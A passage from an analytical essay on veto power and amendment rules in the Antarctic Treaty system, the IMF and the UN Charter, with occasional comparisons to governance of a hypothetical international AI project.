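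Shibata worries about the precedent. In his view, the treaty entitles a state to a vote once it has done the research, so refusing one for political reasons adds a condition that is not in the text. Ukraine and some European governments have looked for a legal basis in Article X, which commits the parties to try to prevent activities in Antarctica that violate the treaty's principles. Those principles include peaceful use, and the treaty's preamble refers to the United Nations Charter, which Russia violated by invading Ukraine. Shibata finds this argument "extremely tenuous" and fears that members could later use it against other applicants, such as a state with a poor human rights record. He would limit the precedent to states that actively help one consultative party attack another.

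The rejection of Belarus's application also shows that the treaty treats states that already have a vote differently from applicants. Belarus, which supported the invasion of Ukraine, cannot get a vote, even though Russia launched the invasion and keeps its vote permanently. An AI agreement that gave states votes based on their activity would face a similar problem if existing voters judged the applicants.

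### Amending the treaty

Article XII contains two amendment procedures. Under the first, the consultative parties can amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement, and the change takes effect once all of them have ratified it. Each of the 29 consultative parties can therefore block an amendment, either by withholding agreement or by not ratifying.

The other 29 parties have no say in amendments, but any that has not ratified an amendment within two years of its taking effect is deemed to have withdrawn from the treaty. The 1963 test ban treaty binds outvoted parties to an amendment, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves them under the old text. The Antarctic rule instead requires parties without a say to accept the change or leave. This prevents two versions of the treaty from staying in force side by side for long, but the treaty may lose some members.

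Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, the second procedure has allowed any consultative party to require a conference of all the parties to review how the treaty is working. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties represented, including a majority of the consultative parties. If all 58 parties attended, 30 votes would be enough, as long as at least 15 came from consultative parties.

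The conference can adopt an amendment without unanimity, but the amendment takes effect only under the ordinary rule, which requires every consultative party to ratify it. An outvoted state can therefore still block the amendment by not ratifying it.

The looser vote matters mainly because it can lead to a right to withdraw, and the treaty has no general right of withdrawal. If an amendment adopted at the conference is not in force two years after the United States, as depositary, has sent it to the parties, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later. A frustrated majority can therefore threaten to leave, and a state blocking the amendment has to choose between accepting the change and letting the others go.

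No consultative party appears to have requested such a conference in the 35 years since it became possible. A government would have to want a change badly to take the risk, because a failed amendment would give every member, including its rivals, a right to leave.

### The minerals convention that never took effect

The 1959 treaty does not mention mining. According to the chapter *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in the US State Department's handbook on the Antarctic Treaty system, the negotiators discussed mining but decided it was too early to deal with it. The consultative parties took it up in 1970, after prospecting companies asked about exploring the surrounding ocean. A group of scientists advised that the risks were great but did not rule out mining altogether. The governments then urged their nationals and other states not to explore for or extract minerals while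 they worked out agreed rules.

They finished those rules in Wellington in June 1988, after six years of negotiation. The convention would have allowed mining under strict conditions. For example, no activity could begin until its likely effects had been assessed and judged not to include significant harm to air, water or wildlife.

But the convention could take effect only if all seven states with territorial claims in Antarctica joined it. These are Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The condition makes sense because mining raises the question of who owns the land, which the 1959 treaty had deliberately left open. A claimant outside the convention could have objected that others were licensing companies to mine its territory.

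In 1989 it became clear that not all the claimants would join. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) describes how Australia, joined by France, decided not to bring the convention into force and pushed for comprehensive environmental protection instead. No state ever ratified the convention.

A veto over entry into force only preserves the existing situation, which here was an appeal for voluntary restraint that governments had issued on the understanding that mining rules would follow. Without those rules, the appeal was weak protection against mining and left anyone who hoped to mine unsure whether they could. This probably made the other governments more willing to negotiate again. In 1991 they signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol, which bans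 all mineral activity except scientific research.

Australia and France therefore got a much stricter rule by refusing a moderate one. This worked only because they also had an alternative that the other consultative parties, including those that had just spent six years writing mining rules, were willing to accept.

### Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol

The protocol took effect in 1998. Article 7 bans mining, and Article 25, which people often summarise wrongly, sets the rules for changing the ban. Article 25 provides two routes to an amendment, one open at any time and the other only after fifty years.

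| | At any time | At a review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| To start | A proposal to the consultative parties | A request from any one consultative party |
| To adopt a change | All consultative parties | A majority of the protocol's parties, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991 |
| For the change to take effect | Ratification by all consultative parties | Ratification by three quarters of the consultative parties, including every state that was one in 1991 |
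| States that can block alone | All 29 | 26 |

The rule in the left-hand column has no end date, although it is often described as the rule "until 2048". Paragraph 1 allows amendment "at any time" under the unanimity procedure of the Antarctic Treaty. The consultative parties could use this procedure tomorrow to lift the mining ban if they all agreed, and they could still use it after 2048. In 2048, a second amendment procedure also becomes available.

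On that second route, adopting an amendment and bringing it into force require different majorities. Adoption requires the votes of three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, so at least 20 must vote in favour and up to six could vote against. It also requires a majority of all parties to the protocol. With the 42 parties it had in 2023, that would be at least 22 votes.

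However, the amendment can take effect only if all 26 ratify it. The separate requirement of ratification by three quarters of the current consultative parties has no effect at present, because three quarters of 29 is 22, which is fewer than 26. It would matter only if the number of consultative parties reached 35.

Membership of the 26 was fixed by date, as it was for the nuclear-weapon states. Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia became consultative parties after 1991, so each can block an amendment on the first route but not on the second. The same would apply to Canada if it were admitted. The drafters gave later parties a say in everyday decisions but kept the strongest protection over the protocol's future for themselves.

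Lifting the mining ban also requires a replacement regime. Under Article 25, paragraph 5, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime on Antarctic mining is in force. That regime must include an agreed way of deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must protect the interests of states on every side of the dispute over territorial claims. An amendment to the ban proposed at a review conference must include such a regime, so the parties would first have to write a successor to the 1988 convention. The consultative parties could avoid this condition by acting unanimously, because the first amendment route also lets them amend Article 25 itself.

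Paragraph 5 also lets any party withdraw from the protocol if the conference adopts a change to the mining ban and the change has not taken effect within three years. Withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, the first withdrawals could therefore take effect in 2053.

A single state that wants to mine cannot gain this right by demanding a conference and losing the vote, because the change must first be adopted, with the support of at least 20 of the 26. But if 25 of them wanted mining and one refused to ratify, the 25 could withdraw from the protocol and no longer be bound by its ban. The veto is therefore strong against a small group that wants to mine but much weaker against a large one.

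Article 25 does not end the ban in 2048. A review takes place only if a consultative party asks for one, and the ban continues if nobody asks or if a review conference fails to agree. In 2016 the consultative parties noted that many people believed otherwise, and they adopted a resolution to correct the mistake. In 2023 they reaffirmed their commitment to the ban and revised the wording about it on the treaty secretariat's website.

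*The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), an explainer by the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), a network of environmental groups, correctly rejects the claim that the protocol expires in 2048. But it misstates the majority needed at a review conference as three quarters of the consultative parties. The protocol requires a majority of all its parties and three quarters of those that were consultative parties in 1991.

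The date still matters somewhat because, as Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) points out, the mining ban can come under pressure. Until 2048 a state that dislikes the ban can only try to persuade everyone else, but after that any one consultative party can force a formal debate.

### Consensus and the recent deadlock

The most prominent failures have concerned fishing. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean under a 1980 convention. Its members, 26 states and the European Union, also decide by consensus. In 2009 the commission committed itself to a system of marine protected areas, but it has created only two, near the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and in the Ross Sea in 2016. Its latest talks, in Hobart, Australia, ended on 30 October 2026 without agreement on new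 protected areas or revised rules for catching krill, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026).

Much of the region's wildlife depends on krill, which are small crustaceans. One of the proposals would protect waters off the Antarctic Peninsula, where penguins, seals and whales feed and breed. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that more than 150 scientific studies support this proposal and that it and the other pending proposals would together protect 26% of the Southern Ocean.

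China and Russia withheld agreement to new protected areas from 2021 to 2024. Hong (2025) explains in *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* that both questioned the science and objected to the cost to krill fishing. China also raised gaps in the data and the fair sharing of burdens, while Russia put more weight on legal rights and future access to resources. These objections concern the merits of the proposals, so this looks more like ordinary disagreement than hold-up.

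In October 2024 the same two states blocked the renewal of a krill rule. The rule had spread the permitted catch across several zones so that boats would not concentrate on one feeding ground. It had an end date and renewal needed consensus, so it lapsed, and krill fishing could continue without the zone limits. The mining ban, by contrast, continues by default, so one state's refusal to change it would preserve it.

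The consultative meetings have similarly deadlocked over the emperor penguin, which is losing the sea ice it breeds on as the climate warms. In 2023 most members of the treaty's environmental committee wanted to list it as a specially protected species. China argued that the scientific evidence did not justify a listing and that the meeting could manage human activity in Antarctica but not climate change. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses extinction risk, then still classed the penguin as near-threatened. By May 2026 the scientific committee that advises the treaty's members had judged that it qualified as endangered, but the meeting in Hiroshima still did not agree to list it. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that an overwhelming majority supported the listing but China and Russia opposed it.

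Campaigners blame the process, and ASOC's *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026) calls the pace of decisions "dangerously slow". Hong argues that consensus produces voluntary commitments, such as guidelines for tourists, but struggles to produce binding ones. This is mostly right but a little too broad, because the Hiroshima meeting also set up two specially protected areas on land and revised the management plans of thirteen others, and such measures are binding. But they cover small sites and require members to give up very little. Consensus is harder to reach when a binding rule would make a member give up something it values, or would set a precedent it dislikes.

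Defenders of consensus argue that it treats states as equals and gives all of them a reason to stay. Their best example is the Ross Sea reserve, which covers 1.55 million square kilometres. China and Russia could have blocked it but agreed in 2016 after years of negotiation. If a majority had imposed the reserve on them, they might have left the commission and fished there anyway.

Some evidence suggests that rivals still cooperate under the treaty. All 29 consultative parties attended the Hiroshima meeting, including Russia and Ukraine, although the Ukrainian delegation used it to demand the release of a scientist it said Russia was holding. In January 2026 American inspectors visited Russian, Chinese, Australian and Indian stations, and the parties welcomed their report. It is hard to know how much of this cooperation is due to the consensus rule. The treaty also protects territorial claims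 and keeps military bases off the continent, and governments may value those things enough to stay in the treaty even under a different voting rule.

Hong suggests experimenting with hybrid procedures that would keep every state involved but make it harder for one or two to block a decision indefinitely. The members would have to adopt any such procedure by consensus, so China and Russia would first have to agree to weaken their own vetoes.

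## The International Monetary Fund and the United States' blocking vote

The United States can block the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on its own, although the Fund's founding treaty does not give it a veto by name. The IMF lends to countries struggling to pay their foreign bills. Its 191 members hold very unequal numbers of votes. The most important decisions need 85% of the total vote. The United States holds 16.49%, about one and a half percentage points more than it needs to block them.

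### From quotas to votes

Each member has a quota, the sum it must commit to the Fund. The Fund states quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, whose value follows a basket of five major currencies. A member's quota also affects how much it can borrow and determines most of its votes.

The rest are basic votes, which every member has in equal number. Under the old rule, which the Parliament of Australia reprinted when it considered a change, each member had 250 basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota. As quotas grew and the 250 stayed the same, basic votes became a smaller share of the total. Since 2011 they have made up a fixed 5.502% of all votes.

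The American share of the votes can be calculated from these rules. Under the reform agreed in 2010, the United States had 17.407% of all quotas (IMF, 2010). Quotas account for 94.498% of the votes, so this gave it 0.94498 × 17.407% = 16.449% of all votes. The Fund had 187 members at the time, and an equal share of the basic votes added 5.502% ÷ 187 = 0.029%. The sum is about 16.48%, very close to the current figure.

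Whether a share of that size can block a decision depends on how many votes the decision needs. Most everyday decisions, including loans to individual countries, need only half the votes, according to *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The IMF (2016) lists the financial decisions that need more.

| Required majority | Examples | Blocking share | Can the United States block alone? |
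|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Approving a loan | Half | No |
| 70% | Setting the interest the Fund charges; postponing a repayment | More than 30% | No |
| 85% | Changing quotas; selling gold; changing the standard repayment periods | More than 15% | Yes |

The United States would need at least three other members to block a decision that requires a 70% majority, because it, Japan and China together hold only 28.71% of the votes. It can therefore veto decisions about the Fund's size, structure and gold, but not decisions about which countries get loans, which are the Fund's main business.

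### Amending the articles

An amendment to the Fund's articles needs the support of three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes, and either condition can cause a delay. This happened with two amendments proposed in 2008, for which the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* (2025) lists each member's date of acceptance. The United States accepted both on 10 July 2009, but neither had enough support until February 2011.

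One of the two amendments raised the number of basic votes. Members with 84.66% of the votes had accepted it by the time the Czech Republic, with 0.38%, did so on 28 February 2011 and took it past the required 85%. The other amendment gave the Fund more freedom to invest its money. It passed 85% on 24 January, but it also needed acceptance by 113 members and had only 109. It reached 113 with Samoa, St Kitts and Nevis, Tonga and Gabon, which together held 0.13% of the votes.

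Because the threshold is 85%, a fairly small group of governments could hold up either amendment by being slow to accept it, without opposing it. Changes to the Fund's rules would therefore still face some delay even if the United States always agreed promptly.

The IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) protect three rules even more strongly, since changing any of them requires every member's acceptance:

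- A member may withdraw from the Fund.
- A member's quota cannot change without its consent.
- Only the member itself may propose a change in the official par value of its currency, a rule left over from the era of fixed exchange rates.

Tuvalu has as strong a veto as the United States on these three points. All three protect a member's own position, so the founders probably thought that no member should have to rely on a majority for that protection.

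### How 80% became 85%

The Fund's original articles of 1945, as printed in the US statutes on govinfo, required four-fifths of the votes to change quotas. A member therefore needed more than 20% to block a change. The United States had roughly 30%, so the exact threshold hardly mattered to it.

The United States' share of the votes fell as other economies recovered from the war and newly independent states joined. By the late 1970s it was not far above 20%, and if it had fallen further, the United States would have lost its veto under the old rule. Members had already begun to raise the threshold. A 1969 amendment required an 85% majority for some major decisions, including quota changes after a general review. The Second Amendment, which took effect in 1978, extended this requirement to amendments of the articles. The Irish parliament printed the amendment's full text in the bill approving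 it (Oireachtas, 1977). The current text of the articles, which Justice Canada publishes as part of Canadian law, requires 85% for "any change in quotas".

The six members of the European Economic Community also benefited. They had pressed for an 85% threshold in the 1960s because together they held more than 15% of the votes but less than 20%, so the higher threshold gave them a joint veto. Only the United States was large enough to veto alone, and the change let it keep that power with a much smaller share of the votes.

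The United States has since allowed its share of the votes to fall further, from 17.02% before a round of reforms in 2006 to about 16.5% today. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes this as a choice to make room for new members and reduce the US share of the financial burden, while taking care to keep the US veto.

### The 2010 reform

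On 15 December 2010, the Fund's governors, usually finance ministers or heads of central banks, approved a reform that doubled total quotas and moved about 6% of them to emerging and developing countries. A linked amendment to the articles required all members of the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, to be elected. Previously, the five largest member countries had each appointed a director.

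Robert Kissack, writing for the Barcelona research institute CIDOB, reports that before the reform the five largest members (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) controlled 37% of the votes. China had an obvious complaint, because it was by then one of the world's largest economies but had 3.8% of the votes. The reform made it the third-largest member by votes, mainly at the expense of European countries.

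The IMF quota reform required little of the United States. The Congressional Research Service calculated in *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) that the American quota would rise from about $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion. The extra $56.7 billion would come out of the country's existing commitment to the New Arrangements to Borrow, a supplementary fund, so its total commitment would not grow. Its share of the votes would fall slightly, but it would keep its veto.

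President Barack Obama's administration supported the reform, but the United States could not accept it without Congress, which did not act for five years. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* describes concerns including the influence of countries whose financial and trade strategies were less aligned with American ones. Moving money between the two funds might also require an appropriation, depending on how the Congressional Budget Office counted it.

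Most other members had accepted the amendment long before the United States did. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it by 21 January 2016, after the United States had joined them. Without the American votes, the total would have been about 77%. Even if every other member had accepted, the total without the United States could only have reached a little over 83%.

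The amendment also delayed the quota increase, which could take effect only once the Board amendment was in force and members with 70% of the quotas had consented. Without the United States, the other members could have met the 70% condition but could not bring the amendment into force. Tying the increase to the amendment therefore extended the American veto to the increase, which would otherwise have gone ahead.

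One proposal for ending the delay, published by the World Economic Forum, was to separate the quota increase from the amendment so that members that were ready could pay in. The American share would fall until Congress acted. If every other member had paid for its increase while the American quota stayed unchanged, the United States would have dropped from about 17.7% of quotas to just under 10%, well below the blocking share.

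To make this acceptable in Washington, the governors would have promised not to consider, without American consent, any decision that required an 85% majority. The Executive Board would have made a similar promise and asked the managing director not to submit such decisions without American support. The promise would have lasted until the United States could raise its quota and recover its share. For those few years, the United States would have had a political veto instead of a legal one.

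The proposal had an obvious weakness, which it acknowledged. An administration that accepted it would have to tell Congress that the American veto now depended on other governments keeping their word. The members did not adopt the proposal. *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, an IMF staff paper published on 17 December 2015, proposed giving members yet another six months to consent. Congress approved the reform that week as part of a budget deal, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016.

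For most of those five years, Congress gave the other members no answer. It was not holding out for a better deal from them. A state whose consent a treaty requires usually needs the approval of its own domestic institutions, and these may have no interest in the treaty's timetable.

### New institutions outside the Fund

China and other emerging economies began setting up other sources of international finance before Congress acted. In 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to create the New Development Bank and a $100 billion pool of reserves for members in financial difficulty. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 without the United States as a member.

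The Congressional Research Service reports that observers widely see China's dissatisfaction with its voting share as one motive for the infrastructure bank. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because China had other reasons to want the bank, which finances projects such as roads and power stations and so competes more with the World Bank than with the IMF. But the delay helped China argue that it could not get a fair share of votes in the existing institutions.

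China holds 26.4% of the votes in the new bank, where the most important decisions need 75%. It therefore has a veto there much like the American veto in the IMF, and with a similar margin. China apparently objected less to a system in which the largest shareholder can block decisions than to its own place in it.

### Congress and the current quota increase

The next general review of quotas, the fifteenth, ended in 2020 without any increase, after the United States declined to support one. The sixteenth produced an agreement in December 2023. Every member's quota would rise by 50%, with a matching reduction in the Fund's borrowing. (Some American summaries, such as the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*, say that it doubles quotas, which is wrong.)

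An equal percentage increase leaves every member's share the same, so this deal is less ambitious than the 2010 deal and should have been easier for Congress to accept. But it still can't take effect without the United States' consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) explains that no member's increase takes effect until members with 85% of the quotas have consented. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, including China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, India and Russia.

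The remaining 59 members held 27.22%, of which the United States held about 17.4 points. The other 58 had less than 10 points between them, and the increase needed another 12.22 points, so it cannot take effect without the United States. The reduction in borrowing separately requires consent from lenders with 90% of the New Arrangements to Borrow, and lenders with only 83.90% had agreed by the same date.

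President Joe Biden's administration asked Congress to approve the deal in its budget for fiscal 2025, and Donald Trump's did the same for fiscal 2026. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported in April 2026 that the spending bill passed in March had left the request out. Some Republicans think the deal favours China, because it came with a promise to revise how the Fund distributes quotas. The request then reappeared in an appendix to the fiscal 2027 budget.

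In June 2026 Representative French Hill of Arkansas tried to amend the annual defence bill to authorise an increase of about 41.5 billion SDRs. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) would also have given the Treasury several instructions. For example, American representatives would have had to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the SDR basket unless the Treasury could report that China had met a list of conditions on exchange rates and debt relief.

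This resembles hold-up, since the composition of the SDR basket has little to do with whether the Fund needs larger quotas. But most of the bargaining would take place within the American government. Members of Congress would use their consent, which the administration needs, to control how it votes on other matters. The other 190 governments would be affected without taking part in the bargaining.

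Congress had still not consented by mid-October 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), a summary of a Treasury statement, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was working to secure approval. The Fund had extended the deadline several times, most recently in May 2026, to 15 November (the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)).

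These extensions need only a majority of the votes cast in the Executive Board. The United States can delay the increase for as long as it likes, but it can't use the deadline to make the offer lapse if a majority votes to extend it. It seems sensible that the United States has, in effect, a veto over the increase but not over the extensions, because otherwise a slow legislature could end an agreement by missing a date.

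The delay has cost the Fund little money so far. Without a decision, existing quotas continue, and most of the Fund's lenders have agreed to extend their loans until the quota increase takes effect. In October 2025 six lenders had yet to ratify the extension, which temporarily reduced the Fund's lending capacity by about 2%. Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director, said in April 2026 that "it is not like we run out of money", though she wanted larger reserves in case of a crisis. Because funding mostly continues without a decision, a veto is easier to tolerate, but Congress also has less reason to hurry.

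### Why the veto is hard to remove

Even if all the other members wanted to end the American veto, they would need American consent. Lowering the 85% threshold takes an amendment, which itself needs 85% of the votes. Increasing the basic votes would dilute every large member's share, but that also takes an amendment. On the 2010 figures, basic votes would have to grow from 5.5% of the total to about 14% before the United States fell to 15%. Raising the other members' quotas faster than the American one also needs 85%, as does any change in quotas. The other members cannot cut the American quota directly, because no member's quota can change without that member's consent.

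The requirement that members holding 85% of quotas consent to an increase protects the American veto even when Congress does nothing. A member that does not consent keeps its old quota, so its share shrinks as the others pay in. If the sixteenth review had let willing members go ahead, and everyone except the United States had taken the 50% increase, the American share of quotas would have fallen to about 12%, too little to keep its veto.

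The same rules explain why voting shares have lagged behind changes in the world economy. The Congressional Research Service notes that China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. China's share of IMF votes is still about 6%. No member has to accept a smaller quota, so shares usually change only when the Fund creates new quotas and gives some members more of them, which requires American consent.

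The Fund has a formula meant to guide the distribution. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) gives its weights: 50% for economic output, 30% for openness to trade and other cross-border flows, 15% for economic variability and 5% for international reserves. Members use the results to argue their case in negotiations but do not have to follow them.

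Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, in *A Challenging Imperative*, a report published by Boston University, estimated what would happen if they did. Redistributing all quotas strictly by the current formula would have these effects on votes:

| | Current share | Under full realignment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 13.99% |
| China | 6.08% | 13.84% |

The United States would lose its veto and China would not gain one, though both would come close. To block a decision, China would need partners with a little over 1.16% of the votes, and the United States would need partners with a little over 1.01%. Several middle-sized US allies could each supply that much, so the United States could usually still block a decision it strongly opposed, but it would first have to persuade at least one other government.

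Colodenco and colleagues call full realignment a "non-starter". The United States opposes it, and many poor countries would also lose from it, especially in sub-Saharan Africa and other regions with slow growth. The formula also relies heavily on market exchange rates, which make developing economies look smaller than they do when measured by what money buys locally. Raising basic votes alone would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. There may be no redistribution that all the dissatisfied governments would support.

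The paper therefore recommends a simpler formula, more basic votes, a separate increase for China and compensation for the poorest countries that lose out. Bessent has also called for a new formula, but he wants future reviews to depend first on whether the Fund needs more money. Lawder noted in April 2026 that Bessent had given no details of the formula. Any realignment needs American votes, so the United States can wait for one that keeps its voting share above 15%.

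Campaigners have proposed a different change, which would require major decisions to have the support of a majority of member states as well as a majority of shares. The Bretton Woods Project says this would give developing countries a larger part in decisions. It would do so by letting them block more proposals. Unless members also lowered the 85% threshold, the United States would keep its veto and decisions would be even harder to pass.

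### What an index of voting power measures

A member's power over the result can differ from its share of the votes. For example, a member with 49% of the votes has no power if another member has 51% and a simple majority decides. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often each member is critical, meaning that a winning combination of members would lose without it.

In a hypothetical fund with four members, A has 40 votes and B, C and D have 20 each. The members can split between yes and no in sixteen ways, including the one in which nobody votes yes.

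With a required majority of 51, eight combinations win: A with one other member (three combinations), A with two others (three), all four together, and B, C and D without A. A is critical in the six where it has one or two partners. B is critical in two, when it votes with A alone and when it votes with C and D without A. C and D are also critical in two each. The counts add up to twelve, so A's index is 6 ÷ 12 = 50%.

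Raising the required majority changes the picture:

| Required votes | Winning combinations, out of 16 | A's index | Index of each other member | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 8 | 50% | 16.7% | Nobody |
| 70 | 4 | 40% | 20% | A |
| 85 | 1 | 25% | 25% | Everyone |

Raising the threshold to 70 votes gives A a veto but lowers its power index. At 85 votes, the fund can act only if all four members agree, so A has no more power than a member half its size. The number of winning combinations, a rough measure of the fund's capacity to act, falls from eight to one.

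Studies of the IMF show the same pattern. As Petróczy recounts, the economist Dennis Leech found in 2002 that the United States' power was much greater than its share of votes, but declined more steeply than any other member's as the required majority changed. Leech also concluded that the 85% rule severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions. Petróczy's own calculations for the Fund agree with this.

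A country's voting power can also rise when its share of the votes falls. Dreyer and Schotter (1980), as summarised by Petróczy, found 38 such countries in their study of the Second Amendment, measuring power by the Banzhaf index. Economists call this the paradox of redistribution. It can occur in any weighted voting system with at least seven voters, because a member's power depends on how its votes combine with everyone else's. A country that negotiates an extra half a percentage point of the votes may therefore gain no power.

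By accepting the 85% threshold, the United States kept its veto but gave up some power to get decisions passed. That was a good exchange for a country mostly satisfied with the Fund as it was. It would be less suitable for a government that needed the organisation to adapt quickly, as the largest member of a joint AI project might.

### Influence without votes

Formal votes probably explain only part of American influence in the Fund. The political scientist Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that international organisations work under two sets of rules. In ordinary times the formal procedures apply and give smaller members more say than their economic weight would suggest. When an issue matters a great deal to the leading state, informal practices let it take control temporarily.

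The United States can influence a Fund loan well before a vote. American officials have close contact with the management and staff, and can press for the terms they want while the loan is still being negotiated. By the time the Executive Board sees the proposal, there may be little left to decide. Stone argues that other members accept this because the United States could often act outside the Fund if it did not get its way. In his account, they prefer occasional interference to losing its participation, provided that it lets the ordinary rules operate most of the time.

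Lending is a good test of the argument because the United States has no veto over individual loans. If only formal votes mattered, its allies should be treated no better than other borrowers. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies that suggest they are treated better. One of them, Dreher and Jensen (2007), found that governments close to the United States and other large Western economies received loans with fewer conditions, especially before elections. These statistical patterns do not show how the influence worked, and some of it may also come from European governments that share American preferences. The veto is unlikely to be the main cause, however, since it does not apply to loans.

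Senior appointments also give members influence outside the voting rules. By custom, an American has always been the Fund's first deputy managing director. In 2011 the Fund created an additional deputy post, which by custom a Chinese citizen has held for more than a decade. This gave China some recognition while its larger quota awaited approval by the US Congress.

If Stone is right, removing the American veto would change less than critics of the veto hope. The United States could still use its contacts and its ability to act outside the Fund, and might use them more often. His account may also explain why American governments have been willing to let their formal voting share decline, because they had other ways to get what they most wanted.

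Defenders of the veto usually argue that it keeps the largest contributor in the Fund. The United States has committed about $112 billion through its quota and another $76 billion through the New Arrangements to Borrow, together 14.5% of the Fund's main lending resources. Congress has twice taken years over reforms that preserved the veto and required no increase in the total American commitment. It seems unlikely to readily support an organisation whose other members could change the quotas or sell the gold against American wishes.

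States sometimes pay without getting a veto, or even votes, in return. China has committed about $40 billion to the IMF through its quota and about $63 billion in supplementary funds, which do not affect its voting share. The United States belongs to the African Development Bank, where Nigeria has more votes. The sums there are much smaller, and a large contributor may accept less control over an organisation it cares less about. The veto probably helps keep the United States committed to the Fund, but nobody has tested whether it would leave without one.

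## The UN Charter and Security Council renewals

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto amendments to the UN Charter. Only one of them voted to enlarge the Council in December 1963, yet all five had ratified the enlargement by the end of August 1965. This is the main evidence that a designated party may give way under political pressure. By contrast, the US Congress has twice held up IMF reforms that most other members had already accepted.

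The Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can also veto most of the Council's own decisions, including decisions to renew a monitoring body or continue sanctions relief.

### The rule in Article 108

The Charter is the UN's founding treaty, signed in 1945. Under Article 108, printed in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, two thirds of all UN members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. Two thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The amendment takes effect for every member, even those that voted against it or never ratified it.

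The other UN members can adopt a Charter amendment over the objections of all five permanent members, whereas under the Non-Proliferation Treaty a nuclear-weapon state can stop an amendment at the conference. A permanent member can still block the Charter amendment by refusing to ratify it for as long as it likes, but by then most UN members have already approved the text.

Article 109 allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it alone. But any change the conference recommends needs the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment, including those of all five permanent members.

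### The enlargement adopted in 1963

The UN grew from 51 members in 1945 to 113 in 1963, mainly because colonies in Africa and Asia became independent. The Security Council still had eleven seats, five permanent and six elected. Johnson (1965), in *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter*, counted 61 African and Asian states among the UN's 114 members that year. Those 61 states held two of the six elected seats and shared a third with Eastern Europe.

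On 17 December 1963, the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Security Council, bringing its membership to fifteen, and to raise the number of votes needed for a Council decision from seven to nine. Adoption required 76 votes. According to the UN General Assembly's *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council* (1963), the vote was 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions. A companion amendment enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27.

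Johnson's message gives the permanent members' votes, and the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* gives the dates of ratification.

| Permanent member | Vote on enlarging the Council, 1963 | Ratification, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| China (the government in Taiwan) | In favour | 2 August |
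| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The Assembly had asked members to ratify by 1 September 1965. By the end of June about 80 had done so, more than the 76 required, and the amendments still needed ratification only by China, France and the United States. They took effect on 31 August, the day the United States ratified.

### Why all five ratified

The permanent members gave up very little. They kept their seats and vetoes, and the new seats were all elected, with two-year terms.

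Refusing would also have had drawbacks, especially for the United States and its allies. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's April 1965 hearing, *United Nations Charter Amendments*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that if the Council stayed at eleven members, he expected the African and Asian states to try to take the existing elected seats. Latin American and European states regarded those seats as theirs, so they supported enlargement too. Leaving the Charter unchanged, which was the default outcome, would not have preserved the existing distribution of seats.

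Rusk had also counted the likely votes in a larger Council, where a decision would need nine. The United States, Britain, France and the government in Taiwan made four, and four more could come from the two Latin American seats and the two for Western Europe and other states. The United States would then need only one African or Asian partner. To stop a resolution without using its veto, it needed seven states to withhold their votes, which it could find without African or Asian help. He told the senators that the enlargement would not work against American interests.

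The Soviet decision is harder to explain. *Obvious Need For More Security Council Members*, a newspaper article of December 1960, reported that Moscow had long opposed any amendment until the communist government in Beijing held China's seat. Yet the Soviet Union became the first permanent member to ratify. Rusk said that Moscow had given no reason, but he thought the change was "undoubtedly" related to its view of the African and Asian states. The Soviet Union was competing for influence among them, and keeping them off the Council would have been awkward. Beijing had also announced that it would not object if the Council was enlarged before it gained China's seat, so Moscow's condition no longer served much purpose.

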